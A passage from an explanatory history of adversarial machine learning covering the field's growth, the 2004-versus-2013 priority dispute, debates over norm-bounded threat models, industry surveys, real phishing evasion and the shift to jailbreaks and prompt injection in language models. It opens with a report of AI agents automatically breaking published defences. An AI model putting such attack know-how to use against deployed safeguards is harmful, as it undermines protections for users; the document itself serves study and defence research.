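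Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only about an eighth of the real defences. Giving the models a published attack on the same defence hardly helped.

In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. A combination of several agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Newer models would probably do better. Such an agent reads each defence before attacking it, so it could automate some of the adaptive testing that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do. A conference could run one on every submission. In early 2025, this would have cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

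## The growth of the literature and the dispute over who was first

In 2017 Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on adversarial examples posted to the preprint server arXiv in the previous two years. By the summer of 2026, that many were appearing about every three weeks. Biggio and Roli thought the rapid growth had also led to a misconception about when the field began.

### Counting the papers

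Most figures for the growth come from the list of papers that Nicholas Carlini kept until September 2025. Carlini (2019), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, put the total in August of that year at over 1,000 papers, with more than one new paper a day. In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gave the ten-year total as over 9,000 papers at one point and almost 10,000 at another. The list had 13,697 papers when it stopped, and its continuation at Waseda University had added 2,806 by 1 September 2026.

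| Period | New papers a day | Counted by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.2 | Biggio and Roli |
| August 2019 | just over 1 | Carlini |
| August 2019 to September 2025 | nearly 6 on average | Carlini |
| 2024 to September 2025 | about 8 or more | Carlini |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 8 | Waseda University |

The fourth figure is rough because the 2024 talk gave only round numbers. The table seems to show growth levelling off at about eight papers a day, but Waseda and Carlini chose papers in slightly different ways.

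In *Adversarial Examples (Related Work)*, Lorenz describes maintaining a list of papers modelled on Carlini's. A program uses word counts to estimate the probability that each new paper is about adversarial examples, and about twice a week Lorenz removes the ones that do not belong. The list includes papers of any quality that deal mainly with adversarial examples or use them extensively. Carlini probably compiled the original list in much the same way.

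Waseda trained a program on Carlini's entries using logistic regression, one of the two methods in Lowd and Meek's spam filters. The program lists every paper that scores at least 40%. On held-out papers, a random paper from Carlini's list scored higher than a random paper not on it 99.8% of the time.

Only a small share of papers are about adversarial examples, so a program that wrongly accepts even a small fraction of the others can add many wrong entries to a list of the literature. When Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers for defences to test, their naive Bayes classifier marked just over 10,000 (1.6%) as possibly relevant. Suppose that 160 of every 10,000 new papers belong on the list, and that a program finds 152 of them and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. Of the 250 papers it adds, 98 do not belong, or almost two fifths.

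The real error rate of Waseda's list may be much lower, but its entries for August 2026 include a benchmark for recognising machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. They also include many papers on prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a language model. It is unclear how many of these Carlini would have kept. Adding the two lists gives 16,503, but they use different standards for including papers.

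The growth of arXiv explains only a small part of the rise. ArXiv received two to three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017. At that rate, the roughly 75 papers a year that Biggio and Roli counted would have grown to about 200, while Carlini's list was gaining close to 3,000 a year by the end of that period. But machine learning grew much faster than the rest of arXiv, so much of the remaining increase may just reflect more people working in machine learning.

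The arXiv counts also make the contrast with the years before 2013 look larger than it was. Researchers on spam and malware mostly published at conferences and often posted no preprint. Biggio's group put its 2013 paper on arXiv only in August 2017.

### Other counts

Counts that go beyond arXiv are larger. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, found that 8,984 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024 had at least one author in China. It put these at 27% of the world total, which implies about 33,000 articles worldwide. This count covers more than adversarial examples, since adversarial machine learning also includes poisoning. Output from China doubled over the period and output from India grew almost fivefold, while output from the United States fell by 9%. The later growth may therefore have different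 causes from those that drew American laboratories to the subject around 2014.

For the early years, *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers that later surveys of AI security cite. Both kinds were rare until about 2015. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers in 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. The gap seems to narrow after 2022, but surveys take time to write, so they miss much recent work.

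*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* found more than 400 papers on adversarial attacks and defences over three years at six major conferences. About 74% of the papers at machine learning conferences were mainly about defence, but only 40% of those at computer vision conferences were.

Citation counts are a poor guide to who was first. The 2013 paper by Szegedy's group has several times as many citations as the one by Biggio's group, and far more than any of the spam papers from 2004 and 2005. Most of its citations come from people who joined the field after 2015, worked on deep networks, and started from that paper.

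### The case against 2014

Biggio and Roli say the "primary misconception" about adversarial machine learning concerns when it began. They cite eleven recent papers that implicitly date the field's start to 2014, eight of them in computer security, where researchers might have been expected to know the older work. As evidence of an earlier start, they point to the spam studies of 2004 and 2005, the Berkeley taxonomy, the NIPS workshop of 2007 and the AISec workshops, which reached their tenth edition in 2017. Biggio was still making the point in October 2025, with a slide headed "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!"

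They are clearly right about the date. Their other claim, that researchers on deep networks independently rediscovered results already known in the older field, needs more checking. The main examples from the 2017 survey and the 2025 talk follow.

| Idea | Earlier work | Later work on deep networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated gradient steps within a limit | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Kurakin and colleagues, 2016; Mądry and colleagues, 2017 |
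| Attacking a substitute model | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Papernot and colleagues, 2016 |
| Going well past the boundary | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Carlini and Wagner, 2016 |
| Training on simulated attacks | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 |

Biggio and Roli add that some researchers had begun to present adversarial examples as a new threat to malware detectors, although Biggio's group, and then Šrndić and Laskov, had already evaded such detectors.

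### Repeated gradient steps

The claim about gradient steps is well supported. Both attacks take repeated small steps within a limit and differ mainly in the direction of each step. Biggio's group lowered the classifier's score $g$ by stepping along $-\nabla g$, while Kurakin's group raised the loss $L$ by stepping along $\text{sign}(\nabla L)$.

With two classes, lowering the score and raising the loss come to the same thing. For a malicious input, the usual loss is $L = \log(1+e^{-g})$, and the chain rule gives

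$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}\,\nabla g.$$

The fraction is always positive, so the loss rises fastest in the direction in which the score falls fastest. The remaining difference between the attacks is Kurakin's use of the sign function. If the gradient of the score is (3, −4), Biggio's attack lowers the first feature by three units for every four that it raises the second, while Kurakin's changes both by the same amount. The sign version suits a limit on the change to each pixel.

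The attack by Biggio's group also had the optional mimicry term, which the later attack lacks, and Mądry's group added a random starting point. But a reader of the 2013 paper would have recognised the later method. Neither group invented the underlying algorithm, which had been a standard tool of optimisation since the 1960s.

Mądry's group instead contributed evidence that a network trained against this attack also resists others. In his own timeline, Biggio credits them with the first successful use of adversarial training "to generalize across many attack algorithms".

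### Training on simulated attacks

The comparison with Dalvi's group is much weaker. Biggio and Roli describe the 2004 filter as "based on iteratively retraining the classifier on the simulated attacks", and so as not very different from adversarial training. But Dalvi's group calculated the effect of the disguises rather than adding disguised spam to the training data, and in the repeated game the classifier retrained in each round was the spammer's model of the filter.

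Both methods are meant to prepare a classifier for future attacks. Lowd and Meek's retraining on padded spam and Globerson and Roweis's training against deleted features are closer precursors, but unlike Szegedy's group in 2013, neither group generated new attacks against the current classifier throughout training.

The comparison with Carlini and Wagner is also loose. Their attack can aim for high confidence, but it minimizes the change needed to reach that confidence, whereas Biggio's attacker seeks the lowest possible score within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

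Biggio and Roli mistakenly credit a 2008 paper with first proposing that a classifier give partly random answers to confuse attackers. Lowd and Meek had already considered this in 2005.

### Who found the gradient attack first

In a 2018 lecture at a computer security workshop, Goodfellow called the two gradient discoveries of 2013 concurrent and said that Biggio's had come out earlier. Biggio's group presented theirs in September 2013, and Szegedy's group posted theirs in December. The gap looks longer on Biggio and Roli's timeline because they date each paper by when it appeared at a conference or in a journal, which moves Szegedy's to 2014.

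Biggio published first, but Szegedy probably found adversarial examples earlier. Szegedy's own dating and the 2012 email from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, both put Szegedy's discovery before February 2013, when the malware detector that prompted Biggio's attack appeared, though this evidence relies on recollection. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, and there is no sign that either group knew of the other's work.

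Biggio's wording has changed. In 2017, Biggio and Roli wrote of a "parallel discovery". In the 2025 talk, he described Szegedy and Goodfellow's group as "independently re-discovering" adversarial examples, which implies that they came second, but on another slide he called it an "independent discovery".

It is harder to say who first showed that adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow credits Szegedy's group with observing this first. Biggio's group ran an earlier experiment, but tested transfer only between classifiers of the same type. Szegedy's group reported the more surprising result, that examples transferred between networks that differed in size or training data.

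### What the deep-network papers added

The older work gave no reason to expect that a good image classifier would fail on a picture that looks unchanged. A spammer who adds twenty words to a message changes it visibly. The digits altered by Biggio's group also looked different, and they fooled a linear classifier, so Szegedy's group produced the first altered images that fooled a nonlinear one.

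Biggio and Roli concede that what Szegedy's group found was surprising. By their account, the group expected to see changes to the background or to the shape of the objects, but the changes were almost invisible. This raised a question about what networks learn. The spam researchers had no reason to ask it, because the list of weights showed why "seminar" helped a message get past the filter.

Whether or not they were first, the deep-network researchers also developed attacks on large models that took little computation and, eventually, training methods that made networks measurably more robust on photographs.

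Later writers divide the credit differently. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini, Goodfellow, Mądry and others, cites both 2013 papers for the definition of an adversarial example and traces a "long line of research" back to Dalvi's group. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* dates the first publication on adversarial examples to 2004 and only their name to around 2014, while *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* refers to the problem's "advent in 2013". Carlini's 2018 reading list opens with the paper by Biggio's group, but Carlini's 2024 talk begins the story with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

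### Candidates from before 2004

The starting date of 2004 is not firm either. Wikipedia's article *Adversarial machine learning* begins its history with Graham-Cumming's talk at MIT that January, seven months before the paper by Dalvi's group. The talk described using one learning filter to find the words that would defeat another, which is an evasion attack on a trained classifier. Spammers had been padding their messages for at least a year by then but had not published anything about it.

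Biggio and Roli mention an earlier case from biometrics. In 2002 Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint recognition systems with artificial fingerprints made from plastic-like materials. These were inputs made on purpose to cause a wrong answer, but they worked by closely copying real fingerprints, and the systems failed because they could not tell plastic from skin. A good word attack belongs more clearly to the study of learning systems because it exploits the weights a spam filter has learned.

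The 1993 theorem of Kearns and Li is older still. It concerns learning in the presence of an adversary, which makes it a precursor of poisoning research, but it does not cover inputs altered after training. The attacks on watermark detectors from 1997 onwards are mathematically closer to evasion, though those detectors were not usually trained on examples.

Of these studies, Graham-Cumming's experiment is the earliest published test of adversarial examples in the strict sense, and Dalvi's group was the first to analyze them formally.

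### Why the attention came after 2013

Goodfellow argues that few people were interested in adversarial examples earlier because machine learning did not work well enough. Until about 2013, "mistakes were the rule, not the exception", so another way to cause them was unremarkable. Once networks approached human accuracy on some image benchmarks, confident errors on nearly unchanged pictures needed an explanation.

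This fits computer vision, but not spam filtering. Graham-Cumming's filter and Šrndić and Laskov's malware detector already made few errors, yet attacks on such systems still interested only a small community. In 2012 and 2013, computer vision became highly accurate just as thousands of researchers were about to enter it.

It also mattered that anyone could judge the result of an attack on images. A reader can see at once that an altered picture still shows a panda, but needs an explanation of the detector to understand why forty extra keywords in a PDF matter. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* reports that most researchers tested attacks and defences on image models, even in papers at general machine learning conferences.

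Experiments on images were also easy to run. An altered input needs a correct label, and asking people for one is slow. Goodfellow points out that limiting the change removes this step, because the altered picture can keep the label of the original. The attack itself needs little beyond what training requires. Carlini said in the 2024 talk, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." By contrast, people have to search for the faults in an ordinary compiled program one at a time. The older studies required further work. Lowd and Meek used labelled mail from Hotmail volunteers, and Šrndić and Laskov had to check that their altered files still worked as malware.

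The dates give this explanation some support. Papers stayed rare for about two years after Szegedy's group posted its results. They began to multiply around 2016, after the fast gradient method had made attacks need very little computation and as CleverHans made them easy to run. But researchers need a year or two to read a paper, run their own experiments and publish, so a similar delay might have occurred anyway.

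Famous laboratories probably helped the subject get noticed. Szegedy worked at Google, and Google Brain later ran the NIPS competition. But these laboratories did not write most of the literature. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures for 2019 to 2024, the ten most active companies account for at most 836 articles, about 2.5% of the total. Microsoft published the most of any company, with 140 articles, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences published 545.

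### Two papers from the same year

The 2013 paper by Biggio's group came out first and used a similar method, yet even Shalizi was apparently unaware of it in November 2014, so the method alone was evidently not enough to attract attention.

The comparison covers only two papers, so it cannot show which of the six other differences mattered. Szegedy's group used deep networks and photographs, made invisible changes, posted a preprint, listed a Google affiliation and gave their finding a memorable name. Biggio's group did none of these things. Chance may also have played a part, since one widely read post can bring a paper readers who would never have looked for it.

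Biggio, Nelson and Laskov presented a poisoning attack at ICML in 2012 and posted a preprint on arXiv. Their paper also used gradients and showed pictures of altered digits, but no rush of papers followed. This suggests that a prominent conference, a preprint and pictures were not enough to make the field grow quickly. The comparison is limited, though, because their attack required control of the training data and its labels, which made it harder to try than altering a photograph.

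## Disputes over what the research was for

Papers on defences often described small changes to images as a serious danger to real systems. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* which real attackers would behave as these papers assumed. Goodfellow was a co-author, although his fast gradient method had helped make those assumptions standard.

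Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers, under which the attacker starts with a random image from the data and may change it only within a norm bound. Real attackers care about what the input has to achieve, so the group sorted attacks by what the attacker must preserve.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A given input with a change that people cannot notice | None found |
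| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An embarrassing picture of a particular person, posted to harass them |
| Any input that does not arouse suspicion | A banned visitor's disguise, where guards and face recognition cameras watch the entrance |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

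"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) reported no convincing example of a real product or service where an attacker needed a change that nobody could see. Attackers may prefer to be subtle, but they will use a visible change if it works better. Spammers and malware authors can write their inputs from scratch instead of altering existing ones.

A common example in the literature was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car would misread it. But an attacker who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign down or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, since the wind sometimes blows them down. An altered sign that still looked normal might cause trouble for longer before anyone replaced it, but an attacker could achieve that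 with an ordinary-looking scratch or sticker.

Norm bounds are also a poor measure of what people notice. People barely notice when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, but where a black area borders a white one, the shift changes pixels by their full range, about 32 times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues accepted the criticism and suggested ranking attacks as software engineers rank other threats. They proposed ranking each attack by how much damage it could do, how reliably it works, how easily someone could discover and launch it, and how many users it would affect.

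### Attacks outside the bound

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained, which nobody had broken under the attack rules it was designed for. They changed only background pixels, so that people could still read the digits, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. In a cruder attack, they drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the network and caused an error after a median of six tries.

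Gilmer and colleagues described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had raised the error rate on unaltered images from 4.8% to 12.7%, so this attacker would need about 8 images on average instead of 21. Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers to assume that a defence makes a system less secure if it causes more errors on unaltered inputs.

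Goodfellow disagreed, and the paper includes his objection. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The images that the fast gradient method produces are a tiny share of all possible images, yet most of them fool an undefended network. His objection is strongest when the attacker wants to get a particular input through, such as one picture they want to post, because the classifier's mistakes on other pictures don't help them.

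### A minimal test and a way to study networks

Defenders of the norm-bound problem think that resisting small changes is necessary for security, but not sufficient. An attacker who can change an image freely can also change it slightly, so a network that fails against slight changes cannot withstand that attacker. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, add that the bound let researchers compare methods numerically.

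This argument works for images but not for every kind of input. A spam filter, for example, might fail on tiny changes to its features that no real message could produce. Even for images, the argument supports testing against the bound, not training for it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper on the fast gradient method treated the bound as a toy problem, easy to evaluate, in the hope that solving it would also help with other problems. The best solutions came from training directly for the bound, and they did not carry over to other kinds of change. Evaluation also proved difficult, since by 2018 new attacks had overturned the published results of 18 defences.

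Another reply is that small changes reveal how networks work, whether or not anyone would attack with them. Szegedy's group had studied them for this reason in 2013, and Gilmer and colleagues recommended presenting such work as machine learning research instead of security research. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. On some tasks where machines are more accurate than people, an attacker can reduce the machine's accuracy to that of random guessing, which suggests that people and machines decide in very different ways. (Some adversarial images also fool people who have very little time to look.)

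The scientific case for studying adversarial examples applies well to some of the work. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues on fragile features needed a limit on the changes to inputs but no realistic attacker. The case is weaker for the many proposed defences, because researchers learn little about networks from a broken defence unless someone works out why it seemed to succeed.

### What companies worried about

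For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each organisation, they asked a developer of machine learning models and someone responsible for security, sometimes the same person, which attack would harm the organisation most.

Ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft, and only two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because none of them made cars or drones. The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one. The researchers thought the fear of poisoning might come from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users to post abuse.

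Only 5 of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and 6 were ready to assign staff to it. Twenty-two of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their tools said they lacked the right ones. One security analyst worried more about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware, and said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity firms and none were start-ups, so other companies probably knew even less.

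Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers in six years, so a shortage of research was not the problem.

Practitioners may have been unconcerned because they did not know the attacks. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues tested a small group of practitioners for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021). All of them understood machine learning, but they were familiar with few of the attacks. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners, some of whom had encountered evasion or poisoning, though less often than ordinary security incidents. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues then surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) and found that researchers often assumed an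 attacker with more information than is usually available in practice. If outsiders have little access to a company's models, the company's lack of concern may be reasonable.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, reported that professionals with a background in security worried more about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This is weak evidence because they surveyed only 12 people, some of whom they had recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023. The two results for security had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and neither would be significant after the usual correction for the six statistical tests they ran.

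### What phishers did

Surveys record people's worries rather than attackers' behavior. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of attacks in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). They trace the paper to a Dagstuhl seminar that July, which opened with a talk by Grosse on practitioners' views of machine learning security. They remembered the answer from the talk as "Why do so?"

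They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector used several image classifiers and sent human analysts any page it was unsure about.

In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most common targets. Two of the researchers checked about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had blurred the company's logo in 23 of the 100, cropped images in 20, and left out the company's name in 16. Some had stretched a logo or misspelled words such as "password". None of these changes requires computing a gradient, and phishers had used similar tricks against text recognition for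 decades.

These pages are still adversarial examples in the broad sense, so the study shows that attackers do try to evade image classifiers and sometimes succeed with simple methods.

It is less informative about gradients, because it covered only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A successful maximum-confidence attack would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can be certain how an attacker made a page. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes a related difficulty, that a defender often cannot tell an attack from an unfamiliar but genuine input.

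Facebook's defences against spam suggest why attackers may have little use for the methods in research papers. Its system first checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. It classifies the content only after these checks. The first check stops many attacks that rely on rapid queries. Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which check stopped them, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

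The number of queries, the standard measure of a black-box attack, can also be a misleading guide to the effort involved. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, four teams succeeded with every page. The winners used 320 queries, the third-placed team 608 and the fourth 9,982. The winners were two specialists who finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated most of its attack. The winners deliberately waited to see how others did, so the number of days overstates their effort, but their low query count clearly depended on expert knowledge of web pages.

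Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five included an experiment on a real system. The preference for images had therefore spread beyond computer vision to security research.

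*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others, rather than a new search, to say that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It also argues that such attacks are likely to be rare because outsiders can't see the detector's gradients, can't easily query the detector, and can't change one property of network traffic without affecting others.

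### When a robust model pays

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argued that most companies should not train robust models, and used a simple calculation to explain why. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, the robust model handles attacks as well as other inputs, and all errors cost the same. The robust model then makes fewer errors if

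$$p(A-z) > (1-p)z, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad pA > z.$$

The left side of the first inequality is the share of all inputs that are attacks and that the robust model stops. The right side is the share that the robust model gets wrong but the ordinary model gets right. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate for the inequality to hold.

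The network that Mądry's group trained on CIFAR-10 lost 7.9 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. By this formula, it would be worth using only if attacks made up more than 8.3% of its inputs. The strongest attack the group tried still fooled it more than half the time, which raises the threshold to about 15%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a similar comparison that put the threshold for another robust network at 7.1%.

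The 8.3% threshold falls if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. A bank may recover money from an honest borrower who should not have received a loan, but probably not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much, the threshold is about 0.09%, or one input in 1,100.

The calculation also treats the number of attacks as fixed, although a model that is easy to fool may attract more of them. And attacking a model takes less expertise than it used to, because language models can now break some published defences. Phishers, who had no reason to learn about gradients before, may now be able to attack models without that knowledge.

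Robust training has helped in some security applications. In the 2025 talk, Biggio described a filter that protects websites from SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. Training the filter against altered attacks raised its robustness from 40% to more than 90%. Biggio thinks that securing a model in isolation is difficult in general but may work when inputs have few dimensions and attackers can change little. Early success is therefore less likely with images, which have thousands of dimensions.

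### The move to language models

Research on language models mostly stopped using the norm bound. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, describe a shift from small changes in the input to attacks that work through the meaning of a text, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developers tried to prevent.

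For images, the limit on the size of the change ensured that the original label still applied. It doesn't serve that purpose for language models, whose developers want them never to give certain answers. Any text that produces one of those answers is a successful attack, however long or strange it is.

Rando and colleagues argue that this makes the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They first published the paper in February 2025 under a milder title, "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate". The table summarises their main comparisons.

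| | Image classifiers | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | A harmful answer, with no formal definition of harm |
| Attacker's limits | A small change to each pixel | Usually none on the text, and in some studies the attacker can also retrain the model |
| Finding strong attacks | Automatic search along the gradient | Automatic search works poorly on text, and people often do better |
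| Measuring success | Accuracy on a test set | The judgement of a person or another model |
| Repeating a test | Easy with a public model | Difficult if a company changes its model without notice |

Using another language model to evaluate answers can introduce errors that counting wrong labels does not. The judging model may count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless to an attacker. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. A model that refuses every request also looks completely safe, so testers have to measure its usefulness too.

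Biggio drew the same contrast in 2025. The older research studied toy problems with a clear mathematical form and still made little progress in twenty years. Attacks on language models are more realistic, but security is "ill-defined" and therefore harder to evaluate. Researchers now study attackers who can submit any input to widely used systems, which in one respect is what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for.

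Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their pessimism, including that the problems look harder only because the field has finally begun to study real security problems. Another is that preventing jailbreaks might be simpler than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain answers, not get every answer right. They reply that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways and can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but attribute this mostly to progress against typical attacks rather than the worst ones.

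They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to improve real security or scientific understanding. In their view, a security paper can study a vaguely defined problem if the harm is clear and immediate, but a scientific paper should choose a narrow, formal problem, such as robustness to norm-bounded perturbations. They argue that if researchers cannot solve such problems, they have little hope of solving broader ones.

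That inference is doubtful, because solving a formal problem may not help with the broader one. Mądry's MNIST network resisted attacks within the norm bound, but a line drawn across the digit could still fool it. A formal solution is also not always necessary, because a company can protect users with several imperfect checks, as Facebook did against spam. Rando and colleagues grant that such layered systems reduce harm, but warn that outside researchers are less able to test them as they become more complex and secret.
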